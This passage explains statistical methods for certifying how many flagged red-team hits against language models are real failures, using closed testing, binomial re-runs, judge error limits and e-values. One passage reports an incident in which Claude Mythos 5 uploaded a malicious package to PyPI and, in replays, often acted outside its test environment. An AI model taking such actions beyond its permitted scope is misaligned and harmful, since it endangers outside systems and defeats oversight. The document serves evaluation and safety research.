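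Local tests can be built without a separate p-value for each hit. Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, apply closed testing to a method that searches for the causes of an outcome by comparing data from different environments. They build a test for each group of candidate causes directly from that method's results. In one simulated data set with ten candidates, the original method found only one cause. Closed testing showed, at 80% confidence, that a particular group of four candidates contained at least three causes, which was the true number.

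A local test can also use e-values, rejecting a group when the e-value for its intersection hypothesis reaches 1/α. Xu and colleagues show that a more general method based on e-values gives d(S) as the special case where each rejected group is assigned an e-value of 1/α and every other group an e-value of zero.

### Could another method give higher bounds?

Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019), in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions*, considered every method that gives a lower bound on the number of real findings, in one set or many, with a fixed probability of being correct. They proved that each method either is a form of closed testing or has a closed testing version whose bounds are never lower and are sometimes higher.

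Any such method already contains local tests. Suppose a method gives a bound b(S) for every set S of hits, and all the bounds are correct simultaneously with probability at least 95%. We can then define a test that rejects S whenever b(S) is above zero. If every hit in S is a false alarm, a bound above zero is an error, which happens at most 5% of the time, so this is a valid local test. Applying closed testing to these local tests gives bounds at least as high as the original ones.

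Before this step, a method may need interpolation, which uses the bound for one set to derive bounds for others that overlap with it. In Hemerik's example, at most ten of the 100 findings with the smallest p-values are false, so any 60 of those 100 include at least 50 real ones. The theorem also assumes that adding hypotheses to the list never raises the bounds for those already on it, which is true of most methods in use.

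A method is admissible if no other valid method always does at least as well and sometimes does better. By a second theorem, which covers methods defined for lists of any size, closed testing is admissible exactly when all its local tests are.

Goeman, Hemerik and Solari call admissibility "a very weak requirement" for a single test. Under mild conditions, any test that uses its full 5% error allowance is admissible. A test that ignored the p-values and rejected at random 5% of the time would therefore qualify, although its bounds would nearly always be zero. Because of the theorem, a team can restrict its search to closed testing, but it still has to choose a local test, and the resulting bounds may be too low to be useful. The theorem covers only methods that limit how often a bound is wrong, so it does not apply to FDR methods.

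### Bounds that need only a formula

Some methods skip the group tests and bound the number of false alarms directly. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous High-Probability Bounds on the False Discovery Proportion*, derived one for lists sorted by p-value. If the false alarms' p-values are independent, then with 95% probability the k hits with the smallest p-values include at most

$$\lfloor 2.16\,(1 + m\,p_{(k)}) \rfloor$$

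false alarms, for every k at once. Here p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value, and the brackets mean rounding down.

For the 200 prompts with eight failures in 20 re-runs, m·p₍ₖ₎ is about 0.42, so the formula gives an upper bound of three false alarms. At least 197 hits are therefore real, compared with 194 from closed testing with the Simes test. However, the formula's upper bound is never below two, so it can't confirm an individual hit or show that a pair contains a real failure.

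Katsevich and Ramdas also give versions for lists in an order chosen before seeing the p-values, for example from an earlier experiment. The judge's scores could supply the order for flagged hits, provided that the evidence used to confirm the hits is separate. In genetic data from the UK Biobank, an analysis with an FDR limit of 10% had linked 1,460 regions of the genome to platelet count. When a related version was used to get the stronger guarantee of 95% confidence that at most 10% of the findings were false, the number fell to 813. For diabetes, it fell from 50 to zero.

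The admissibility theorem implies that closed testing can improve the formula for sorted p-values, and Goeman, Hemerik and Solari improved it in three steps. In their simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, including 200 real findings with moderate evidence, the original formula gave an average bound of 40.6 for the 200 smallest p-values. Interpolation raised it to 71.8, closed testing to 76.4, and sharper local tests to 81.2.

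Meah, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *False discovery proportion envelopes with m-consistency*, examined how such bounds behave as the number of hypotheses m grows. They call a bound m-consistent if its upper limit on the share of false findings in the set selected by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure comes down to the procedure's FDR target as m increases. With a target of 5%, an m-consistent bound on a very long list should allow for little more than 5% false findings.

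They compared four formulas for independent p-values. One comes from the Simes inequality and another from Katsevich and Ramdas. The third uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution can stray from the true one. The fourth is their own and builds on an inequality by Wellner. The table shows the upper bound each formula gives on the share of false alarms, at 95% confidence, when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a 5% target and selects a fifth of the list. The percentages follow from the published formulas.

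| Formula | 1,000 hits, 200 selected | 10,000 hits, 2,000 selected | 100,000 hits, 20,000 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Katsevich and Ramdas | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| DKW | 24% | 11% | 7% |
| Wellner | 16% | 8% | 6% |

The Simes formula multiplies the FDR target by 20, so it is useless here. The formula from Katsevich and Ramdas does best on the shortest list, but it never falls below about twice the target. The DKW and Wellner limits keep falling towards 5%. The DKW formula needs the number of selected hits to grow faster than the square root of m, so it may not work when real failures are rare. The Wellner formula works even when failures are much rarer.

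The table makes the Simes test look worse than it usually is in practice, because the table's figures use only the FDR target and the number of selected hits, while closed testing also uses the individual p-values. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would select the same 200 prompts, and closed testing with the Simes test limits the false alarms among them to six, or 3%. With the same p-values, the DKW formula limits them to 39 and the Wellner formula to eight.

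Even so, Meah and colleagues prove that closed testing with the Simes test can give an upper bound on the share of false findings that stays above the FDR target however long the list becomes. Their model has independent p-values and a fixed amount of evidence per hypothesis. The 2017 paper by Goeman and colleagues gives a more favourable result under a different assumption. If the evidence for each hypothesis grows along with the number of hypotheses, the bound approaches the true share of false findings in any set that makes up a steady fraction of the list. For a team re-running prompts, flagging more hits may therefore not tighten a Simes bound, but running each prompt more times can.

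## What evidence can show that one flagged hit is real?

Closed testing needs valid evidence about each flagged hit, usually a p-value. Most teams start with only the judge's score for each hit, which can't serve as this evidence because it was used to flag the hit. Running the flagged prompt again gives new evidence, but that evidence is only as reliable as the judge that grades the new outputs.

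### Why the score that flagged a hit cannot confirm it

Suppose a team grades 100,000 outputs, all of them harmless, and knows the exact distribution of the judge's scores for harmless outputs. It gives each output a p-value, the share of harmless outputs that score at least as high. These p-values are valid before any selection. The team then flags the top 1%, about 1,000 hits, all with p-values of 0.01 or less. The Simes test rejects any group whose largest p-value is at most 0.05, so it rejects every group of these hits. Closed testing would therefore certify all 1,000 hits as real failures, even though they are all harmless.

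If a hit is a false alarm, a valid p-value is 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. Every false alarm on this list has a p-value of 0.01 or less, so the p-values are not valid for listed hits. The team could correct them here by multiplying by 100, but only because it knows the score distribution and used one fixed cut-off. A set of known false alarms can be used in place of the distribution, under additional assumptions. No single multiplier works when the search uses the scores to choose its next prompt.

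### Re-running the prompt

A fresh re-run avoids the problem because the new output did not exist when the team chose the prompt. The argument needs one assumption, which Madras and colleagues call memoryless sampling, that the model's next output depends on the current prompt and not on earlier prompts or outputs. A fixed model with no memory between conversations satisfies it. The re-runs then behave like independent tosses of a coin whose unknown chance of heads is the prompt's failure rate, regardless of how the search found the prompt.

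The null hypothesis is that this prompt fails at a rate of at most θ. If the team re-runs the prompt n times and sees x failures, the p-value is the probability of at least x failures at a rate of exactly θ:

$$p = \sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

If the rate is below θ, x or more failures are even less likely, so the p-value is valid for every rate the null hypothesis allows.

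With 1,000 flagged prompts, 20 re-runs of each, and θ = 5%, the Bonferroni threshold for confirming a single prompt is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, as before. A prompt needs at least seven failures in 20 to meet it, since seven give a p-value of about 0.000034 and six give about 0.0003.

The team must leave the flagged output out of the count. Adding it to six failures in 20 re-runs would give seven failures in 21 outputs and a p-value of 0.000049, just under the threshold. The team also has to fix the number of re-runs in advance, because a team that keeps re-running until the p-value is low enough will reach the threshold too often.

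Prompts with six failures still contribute to the bound. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts fail six times each and the rest fail at most three times, closed testing with the Simes test certifies that at least 95 of those 100 are real failures, provided the test's assumptions hold.

Madras and colleagues let language models search for patterns in other models' behavior and announce findings on their own judgement, without collecting fresh evidence. Between 40% and nearly 100% of the announced patterns were false, depending on the method. The researchers then spent half of each method's queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them with new queries. This brought the false discovery rate down to roughly the 10% target, but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. The figures show how unreliable findings can be before they are tested on new data, but they don't translate into a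 count of real hits, because the patterns covered many prompts and the guarantee was an average over repetitions.

### Choosing the failure rate

The number of failures needed to confirm a prompt depends on θ. The table shows how many failures in 20 re-runs are needed to confirm one prompt among 1,000, and the chance that each of two kinds of prompt reaches that number.

| θ | Failures needed in 20 | Chance for a prompt that fails 30% of the time | Chance for a prompt that fails 50% of the time |
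|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 7 | 39% | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 20% | 13 | 0.1% | 13% |

A low θ makes a hit easier to confirm but makes the confirmed claim weaker. The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. A prompt that yields a working cyberattack one time in 50 may matter more than one that yields a rude reply half the time. Since each hit has its own null hypothesis, a team can set a lower θ for more serious categories, as long as it does so before the re-runs.

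More re-runs make real failures easier to certify without changing the claim. With 60 re-runs and θ = 5%, a prompt needs 12 failures, and one that fails 30% of the time reaches that number 97% of the time, up from 39% with 20 re-runs. For 1,000 prompts, this requires 60,000 new outputs instead of 20,000.

The null hypothesis also has to specify the sampling settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses words. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict changed between seeds for 5% of requests at temperature 0 and 24% at temperature 1. A prompt could therefore exceed θ at one temperature but not at another. The sensible setting is usually the one users will get.

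Larsen recommends three samples per request at low temperatures, which match the majority verdict of a larger sample more than 97% of the time. Confirming a hit from a long list takes more samples. Even if all three re-runs fail, the p-value at θ = 5% is 0.05³ = 0.000125, so three re-runs cannot confirm a single prompt among 1,000.

### Failures that rarely recur

Many prompts that fail once do not fail reliably. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) took altered prompts that had drawn a harmful response and sampled each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, text prompts drew harmful responses again only 30% of the time on average, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. A prompt with a 15% failure rate has a 2% chance of failing at least seven times in 20 samples.

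Newer agents can be more consistent. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking instructions that led computer-operating agents to do damage. They re-ran 152 successful cases five times each. As graded by a language model, the harm recurred in 57.6% of the re-runs and at least once in 87.5% of the cases. Five re-runs can be enough to confirm a case on a list of 152, because four failures give a p-value of 0.00003 at θ = 5%, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00033. The 19 cases in which the harm never recurred remain unresolved, since an instruction that causes harm a third of the time would cause none in five re-runs about 13% of the time.

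Re-running becomes impractical for even rarer failures. With 1,000 prompts on the list, a team would need about 3,000 re-runs of a prompt whose true failure rate is 2% to show that the rate exceeds 1%. If the team stops at 20, it will almost certainly fail to confirm the prompt, even though the recorded output may be a clear failure.

Some incidents can't be replayed. The run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI lasted 1,881 actions, and repeating it faithfully would mean attacking real systems again. Anthropic instead restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript. Where more than one step was needed, another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses. The results depended heavily on the starting point. From action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, it acted outside its test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of the continuations,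 depending on what evidence the researchers added. From action 67, it did so in about 45%.

A binomial test on such continuations is valid for a narrower null hypothesis, that the model goes on to cause harm at most θ of the time from this point in this simulation. It doesn't give the probability of the whole incident. Anthropic points out that the model may misbehave in a continuation partly because the transcript already contains its earlier misbehavior. Anthropic also notes that further draws from the same action add little precision to its averages across actions, because those draws are highly correlated.

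If "real" refers to the recorded output, none of this matters, because reviewers can settle the question by reading the logs. In closed testing, a hit can then be given a p-value of 0 if they confirm it and 1 if they reject it, as long as the team is willing to treat their verdicts as correct.

### A judge that makes the same mistake every time

So far we have assumed that every failure counted in the re-runs is real. In practice a judge counts the failures, and averaging over re-runs removes only the part of the judge's error that varies from one output to the next. Suppose a prompt asks how to store a dangerous chemical, the model always answers with harmless safety advice, and the judge always mistakes that advice for instructions to cause harm. The hit is a false alarm, but all 20 re-runs will count as failures, giving a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶ at θ = 5%.

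*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the verdict can depend on the judge. When researchers sampled each request 100 times, the success rate was 100% with a keyword-matching judge and 50% with a language-model judge. For one type of attack, the rates were 96.0% and 2.7%, respectively. Sampling more often would not have reduced this disagreement.

The re-run test can allow for these mistakes if the team has an upper limit on them. Let q be the prompt's true failure rate, and let t and f again be the shares of real failures and of harmless outputs that the judge flags. The judge then flags re-runs at the rate

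$$r = q\,t + (1-q)\,f.$$

Suppose the judge's false-positive rate f is at most b. If the prompt never fails, the flag rate r can't exceed b, so b replaces θ in the binomial formula. If the null hypothesis allows failures up to a rate of θ, the flag rate can be as high as θ + (1 − θ)b, so the team tests against that rate. Failures that the judge misses only lower r, so they make hits harder to confirm but don't create false confirmations.

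### Paying for the limit

The team has to estimate b, and the estimate could be too low. A standard method for handling this kind of unknown comes from Berger and Boos (1994). *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments* explains it for particle physics, where a researcher looks for a signal on top of an uncertain background. The researcher computes a confidence interval that misses the true background with probability at most β, takes the largest p-value for any background in the interval, and adds β. Without the interval, the background could be arbitrarily large and the p-value would be 1. Similarly, without a limit on a judge's errors, any number of its flags could be mistakes.

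*Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) describes the same adjustment for comparing two proportions, and *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) uses it for medical tests. However, adding β to every p-value would not work for a long list of hits. With β = 1%, no p-value could be below 0.01, so none could meet the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 hits, which is 0.00005.

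The team needs to estimate b only once, because one estimate serves the whole list. It sets aside β of its 5% error allowance for the possibility that the estimate is too low, and runs closed testing at level 5% − β. The labels used to estimate b must be independent of the re-runs that the judge grades. The bounds can then be wrong in two ways: the estimate is too low, which has probability at most β, or the local test wrongly rejects the set of all false alarms even though the estimate is high enough, which has probability at most 5% − β. The total probability of error is therefore at most 5%. The physics paper stresses that the researcher must choose β and the rule for the interval before looking at the data.

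Suppose people examine 300 harmless outputs and find that the judge wrongly flagged 15. The Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact limits for a proportion, puts b at 8.7% with 99% confidence. With θ = 5%, the team must test against a flag rate of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.087, or about 13.3%. At the remaining 4% level, a prompt among 1,000 needs 11 flags in 20 re-runs instead of seven. If a prompt really fails half the time and is graded without mistakes, it has a 94% chance of reaching seven flags but only a 41% chance of reaching 11. Most of that loss comes from allowing for the judge's errors, and hardly any from the 1% set aside for estimating them.

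### When the limit differs between prompts

This calculation assumes that b holds for every prompt on the list. The 300 labels measure the judge's average error rate, which can be low even if the judge is usually wrong on particular prompts. Suppose a search covers 100,000 prompts on which the model never fails, and the judge always wrongly flags the outputs of 1,000 of them and never flags the rest. Its average error rate is 1%, but the flagged hits are exactly those 1,000 prompts. Every re-run is flagged again, so the team wrongly certifies all 1,000 as real failures.

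The team would discover this problem if it took its labelled outputs from re-runs of the flagged prompts and chose them before the judge saw them. These re-runs are a better source than ordinary outputs, but they still yield only an average across prompts. If the judge always misreads 100 prompts on the list and never misreads the other 900, b is about 15%, and the 100 misread prompts easily pass the test.

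*A Coin Flip for Safety* traces such variation to three sources: attacks distort the text that models produce, models differ in style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) address this variation by grouping outputs according to the judge's confidence and estimating its error rates in each group. Their method is designed to estimate a model's overall failure rate accurately. It bounds the judge's error rates with 75% intervals, which would miss the true rates far too often to support a 95% guarantee.

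Stricter limits for each group use up labels quickly. If the team spreads its 300 labels over 20 categories and divides the 1% allowance among them, each category has 15 labels and an allowance of 0.05%. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on those 15 outputs, the limit for the category is about 40%. And the judge's errors may still vary from prompt to prompt within a category.

Reusing old labels carries a similar risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that applying a judge's measured error rates to a new model assumes the judge treats both models' outputs alike. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) adds that more labels narrow the interval but don't remove the need to assume that the error rates carry over.

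People don't need b if they read the re-runs that the judge flagged. If they confirm seven failures out of 20 re-runs, the prompt has failed at least seven times, even if the judge misjudged other re-runs, and the original binomial p-value is valid provided the readers are right. They would have to read at least seven outputs for each of the strongest hits, which may be practical for a few dozen prompts but probably not for 1,000.

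### Certifying a whole model with an imperfect judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) makes the most developed use of judge error rates in a formal test, but it tests whether a model's overall failure rate is below a tolerated value c rather than whether a particular flagged hit is real. Its null hypothesis is that the model fails too often, so rejecting it means declaring the model acceptable.

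The test uses a small set of outputs with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts. The small set provides estimates of t and f. These turn the tolerated failure rate c into the flag rate that the judge would produce at that failure rate, c′ = f + (t − f)c. The model passes if the judge's flag rate on the large set is below

$$c' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{c'(1-c')}{n_J} + \frac{c^2\,t(1-t)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-c)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}.$$

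Here n_J is the number of outputs in the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the small one. The three terms under the root account for chance variation in the flag rate and in the estimates of t and f. With few human labels, the last two terms are large and the model has to do better to pass.

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the probability of passing an unacceptable model to 5% plus an error term that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each of the three sample sizes. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee described in their abstract. The test relies on a normal approximation, which they acknowledge may be poor when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is tiny. They suggest Clopper–Pearson limits as a remedy.

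In simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerated failure rate of 25%, repeated 1,000 times, the test kept false certifications to the intended 5%. The judge's quality determined whether the test did better than using the 100 human labels alone. By the paper's condition for large samples, if the true failure rate is 15%, the test is less likely than the human labels alone to pass the model when the judge is right 90% of the time on both failures and acceptable outputs, but more likely when the judge is right 95% of the time on both. Results were similar on two collections of online comments and on SafeRLHF, a set of model responses with human safety labels. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling its errors, usually detected acceptable models more often than the test did. A version of the test that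 knew t and f exactly did better than both methods, so much of the difficulty is in estimating t and f.

One of the paper's examples shows how the estimates can mislead. A small model classified comments as hateful or not and was wrong 41% of the time, although the tolerated rate was 30%. In a sample of 25 comments with human labels, the judge wrongly flagged nine of the 17 correct classifications, so the estimate of f was 53%. This raised c′ to 67%. The actual flag rate was only about 45%, so the test passed the model. The researchers picked this sample and three others of 25 because the two tests disagreed. In the other three, the estimates of f for the same judge were 0%, 8% and 16%.

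The estimate of f in that example was too high. For a team confirming flagged hits, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because real failures then seem to be the only explanation for the flags. The test can't simply be reversed to catch this error, because it depends on averages. Its two data sets are independent random samples from the same source, so a single t and a single f describe the judge's average behavior on both. A prompt is on the flagged list because the judge flagged it, and its own f may be much higher than the average.

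Applying the averages to one prompt can give an impossible failure rate. With t = 90% and f = 10%, the implied failure rate is (r − 0.1)/0.8, where r is the flag rate. If the judge flags every output from a prompt, as it did with the chemical safety advice, the implied failure rate is 112.5%.

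## Do dependent prompts break the bound?

The Simes bounds calculated so far assume that the p-values of the false alarms are independent. Those p-values can be independent even when the prompts are very similar. This matters because an automated search often writes new prompts by varying old ones, so a list of 1,000 hits can contain hundreds of near-copies.

### Fixed prompts and fresh re-runs

Suppose a team freezes its list of prompts and then runs each one 20 more times, with a new random seed for every run. The prompts and their unknown failure rates are now fixed, so the only randomness comes from how the model samples its words in each run. If the runs don't influence one another, the p-values are independent.

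One prompt's runs have no effect on another's, even when the two prompts paraphrase the same attack. If the first fails often, it is reasonable to expect the second to fail often too, but only because the first prompt's results are evidence about a failure rate that the two probably share. If both prompts fail exactly 5% of the time, and the first happens to fail seven times in 20, the chance that the second does so too is still about 0.003%.

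How the search found the prompts doesn't matter either. For any given list, the chance that the bounds are wrong is at most 5%, so it is at most 5% on average over all the lists the search might have produced. This is true even for Amazon's loop, in which each round builds on the last.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise in an evaluation into two parts. Prediction noise comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, because another equally good set might have been easier or harder. If the team cares only about a specific set of questions, as in a driving test whose questions are public, only prediction noise matters. A frozen list of flagged hits is such a set.

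Most evaluations have a broader aim, so data noise matters too. Wang gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the difference means little, because a new set of 100 questions would typically change a score by about five points.

Similar prompts are a problem when a team makes this broader kind of claim. Suppose it draws 25 attack templates at random from a large collection, writes 20 paraphrases of each, and finds that the model fails on 30% of the 500 prompts. If these were 500 independent draws, the standard error would be about two percentage points. If all the paraphrases of a template succeed or fail together, the team has only 25 independent draws, and the standard error is about nine points. Re-running the prompts would not reduce it. But using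 paraphrases does not invalidate a bound on the number of real failures among those 500 prompts.

### Where dependence does come from

The way a team runs the tests can make the p-values dependent even when the prompts are fixed. For example, a team might use seeds 1 to 20 for every prompt so that others can reproduce its results. Two nearly identical prompts may then fail on the same seeds. Each p-value is still valid by itself, but the two tend to be low together. Using different seeds for different prompts avoids this, and the team can still publish the seeds so that others can reproduce the results.

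A shared estimate of the judge's errors also connects the p-values, because a limit that is too low can make all of them too small. The share β of the error allowance already covers that case. If the limit is high enough for every prompt, the p-values are independent given the labels used to compute it, so the team can still use the Simes test at the remaining level. The team should also have the judge grade each output separately, because one verdict may affect the next when the judge reads several outputs at once.

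Shared environments are more dangerous. Suppose an agent works in a simulated office, and one setup in ten contains a fault that makes the agent fail every time, while in the other nine it never fails. Averaged over setups, its failure rate is 10% on every prompt, so with θ = 10% every hit on the list is a false alarm. If the team runs all its tests in a single setup, it has a 10% chance of picking a faulty one. Every re-run then fails, each p-value is about 10⁻²⁰, and closed testing certifies the whole list. The probability of error is therefore 10%, twice the 5% the team intended.

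A cache can have a similar effect. Some systems store a finished answer and return it when they receive the same prompt again, so one failure would appear as 20. A cache that stores only intermediate calculations is harmless if the model still samples a new answer each time.

Updating the model during testing causes a different problem. If a prompt fails 16% of the time before an update and 2% afterwards, and the team does half of its re-runs on each version, the average failure rate is 9%, which describes neither version. An update that makes the model less cautious would also raise the failure counts of many prompts together. The simplest remedy is to test one fixed version.

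In the examples of the faulty office and the cache, each prompt's p-value is already wrong because its 20 re-runs are not independent. No local test can correct that, so the team has to start each run in a new environment and turn off any cache of finished answers. The tests below all assume valid evidence for each hit, and differ in how much dependence between hits they allow.

### What the Simes test tolerates

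Ten copies of the same p-value are an extreme case of dependence. The Simes test compares the largest of the ten with 0.05, so it rejects the group exactly when the shared p-value is at most 0.05. If that p-value is uniformly distributed, the probability of a wrong rejection is still 5%. The Bonferroni test rejects only if the p-value is at most 0.005, so its error rate is 0.5%. Fisher's test counts the ten copies as ten separate pieces of evidence and rejects whenever the p-value is below about 0.208, which raises the error rate to 21%. Hemerik warns that Fisher's test tends to reject too often under positive dependence in general.

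The Simes test is valid under a condition called positive regression dependence. To state it, call a set A of possible lists of p-values increasing if raising any p-value in one of its lists gives another list in A. "All the other p-values are above 0.05" is one such set. The condition is that, for every false alarm k and every increasing set A,

$$P\big((p_1,\dots,p_n)\in A \mid p_k\le x\big)$$

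never falls as x rises. In words, evidence that one false alarm has a low p-value must never make high p-values for the others more likely. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives the definition in a form that conditions only on true null hypotheses, which here means on the false alarms.

*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2022) gives a standard case in which the condition holds, where the p-values come from one-sided tests on jointly normal statistics and no two statistics are negatively correlated. The condition is harder to establish for language models. Near-copies of a prompt that share seeds will probably fail together, but a seed that leads one prompt to a failure could lead another to a refusal.

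Under negative dependence, the Simes test can reject slightly too often. This could happen if a judge compared outputs in pairs and the team based its p-values on how many comparisons each output won, because every win for one output is a loss for another. Chi and colleagues prove that for several kinds of negative dependence, a Simes test at the 5% level has an error rate of at most 5.6%, however many hypotheses there are. Running the test at 4.5% brings the error rate back to 5%. In one known example with two negatively correlated statistics, the error rate is 5.01%.

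Hemerik says it is quite hard to find a form of dependence that breaks the Simes test, and considers the test usually valid in practice. Goeman and colleagues point out that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on the same inequality to control the FDR, so a team that already uses it makes the same assumption. Positive dependence usually makes the bound lower than it needs to be. Hemerik, Solari and Goeman (2018), in *Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion*, note that under positive dependence the Simes test uses less than its full error allowance, except when the p-values are perfectly correlated.

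### Tests that hold under any dependence

A team that cannot rule out harmful dependence can use the Bonferroni test. In a group of n false alarms, each p-value has probability at most α/n of being α/n or less. However the p-values are related, the probability that at least one is that low can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is at most α.

Hommel's correction, from 1983, keeps the form of the Simes test but lowers its limits. For a group of n hits it divides α by

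$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n,$$

which is about 7.5 when n is 1,000. The Simes test of such a group at the 5% level becomes a test at about 0.67%. This factor is exactly what the worst case requires. There is an arrangement of 1,000 valid p-values for which the uncorrected Simes test would wrongly reject about 37% of the time. That arrangement is artificial, however, and Blanchard and colleagues call Hommel's inequality "exaggeratedly conservative".

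How much Hommel's correction lowers the bound depends on how strong the evidence is. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, where 200 failed eight times in 20 re-runs, closed testing with the Simes test certified 194 of the 200. With Hommel's correction it certifies 149, and with Bonferroni tests none. If the 200 prompts had each failed seven times instead, the Simes test would certify 160 and Hommel's correction none.

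Dependence also affects how large an error is likely to be. With independent re-runs, a wrong bound will often be too high by only a few hits. With a shared source of error, such as a judge limit that is too low, it may be too high by hundreds, because many false alarms look real at once. The guarantee limits how often the bound is wrong, but not by how much. Strong dependence also makes the FDR less informative, because the average share of false alarms can then be far from the share in the data at hand, as Hemerik and colleagues explain.

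### Permutation tests need something to shuffle

Permutation tests use the data to account for dependence instead of guarding against the worst case. In genetics, researchers might measure thousands of genes in patients with and without a disease. They shuffle the labels "patient" and "control" many times and recalculate all the p-values after each shuffle. Each person's measurements stay together, so shuffling preserves the relations between genes. The researchers can then see how many low p-values tend to occur together when the labels mean nothing, and set their limits accordingly. The method by Hemerik and colleagues uses this to give simultaneous bounds on the number of false findings for a range of p-value cut-offs. *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests* (Vesely, Finos and Goeman, 2021) uses shuffling to build closed testing from statistics that add up evidence, as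 Fisher's does.

Both methods require that shuffling leave the joint distribution of the statistics for the truly null hypotheses unchanged. Vesely and colleagues say that users must argue for this symmetry in each application, and that in some problems it fails even with unlimited data.

A list of flagged prompts rarely has this symmetry. The null hypothesis that a prompt fails at most 10% of the time has no labels to shuffle. Shuffling the labels "flagged" and "not flagged" would not work either, because the team flagged the hits for their high scores.

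A comparison between two models can supply the symmetry. Suppose a team runs every flagged prompt on an old and a new model in 20 batches, with one seed and one environment per batch. If the models behave identically on a set of prompts, the team can swap the labels "old" and "new" within any batch without changing the distribution of the results on those prompts. It could then certify a lower bound on the number of prompts where the models differ, even if the results within each batch are strongly dependent. But this would not show that either model fails more often than θ.

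### Averaging e-values

E-values handle dependence more simply. The mean of a group's e-values is an e-value for the group's intersection hypothesis, because the expected value of a mean is the mean of the expected values, even when the e-values are dependent. A local test that rejects that hypothesis when the mean is at least 20 is therefore valid at the 5% level under any dependence.

Multiplying the e-values would give much higher values but requires stronger assumptions. Ten independent hits with e-values of 2 have a product of 1,024 and a mean of 2. But if the ten e-values are copies of one number that is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, their product is 1,024 half the time, so it averages 512 and is not an e-value. Chi and colleagues show that multiplication remains valid under certain kinds of negative dependence, but positive dependence can make it invalid. If the dependence is unknown,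 the mean, possibly mixed with the constant 1, is the only admissible way to combine e-values that treats them all alike, according to a proof cited by Xu and colleagues.

Vovk and Wang (2021), in *Confidence and discoveries with e-values*, use this test to bound the number of real findings in any set S. As in Genovese and Wasserman's bound, each group is a candidate for the full set of false alarms. A mean of at least 20 rules out a candidate, and d(S) is the smallest number of real failures in S under any remaining candidate. A candidate may include hits outside S, so weak hits elsewhere on the list can lower the mean and therefore the bound.

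The table shows the effect for six hits with strong evidence on lists of different lengths. All the other hits have e-values of zero.

| Hits on the list | E-value of each strong hit | Mean over the whole list | d for the six strong hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 120 | 6 |
| 50 | 200 | 24 | 2 |
| 100 | 200 | 12 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 120 | 6 |

With ten hits on the list, the hardest group to reject that contains a strong hit consists of that hit and the four zeros. Its mean is 200/5 = 40, above the threshold of 20, so closed testing confirms each of the six strong hits individually. With 50 hits, four strong hits and the 44 zeros have a mean below 20, but five strong hits and the zeros do not. At most four of the six can therefore be false alarms, and at least two are real. With 100 hits, the mean of the whole list is 12, so the test can't reject the possibility that every hit is a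 false alarm, and all bounds are zero. Raising the strong hits' e-values to 2,000 lets the test confirm all six again, because even one strong hit together with all 94 zeros has a mean of 2,000/95, or about 21.

Averaging does about as well as Hommel's correction in the example with 1,000 prompts. With the earlier bet, which triples the gambler's money after each failure, a prompt that fails eight of its 20 re-runs has an e-value of about 322. If 200 prompts do this and the other 800 are given e-values of zero, the method certifies 147 of the 200. If the 200 prompts fail seven times each, their e-values are about 83, and the method certifies none.

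Vovk and Wang tried the method on 200 simulated hypotheses, half of them real findings. Among the 50 with the largest e-values, it certified at least 40 real findings at a threshold of 10 (90% confidence) and at least 27 at a threshold of about 32 (97% confidence). They judged the results better than those from Hommel's correction, but compared them on informal scales of evidence rather than at equal error rates.

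They also analysed 3,170 genes in breast tumours. At a threshold of 10, the method certified that at least seven genes differed between two kinds of tumour, while Hommel's correction gave very poor results. This bound depended on an exponent in the e-value formula, and other exponents gave bounds between zero and nine. A team therefore has to choose both its e-value formula and its local test before seeing the results.

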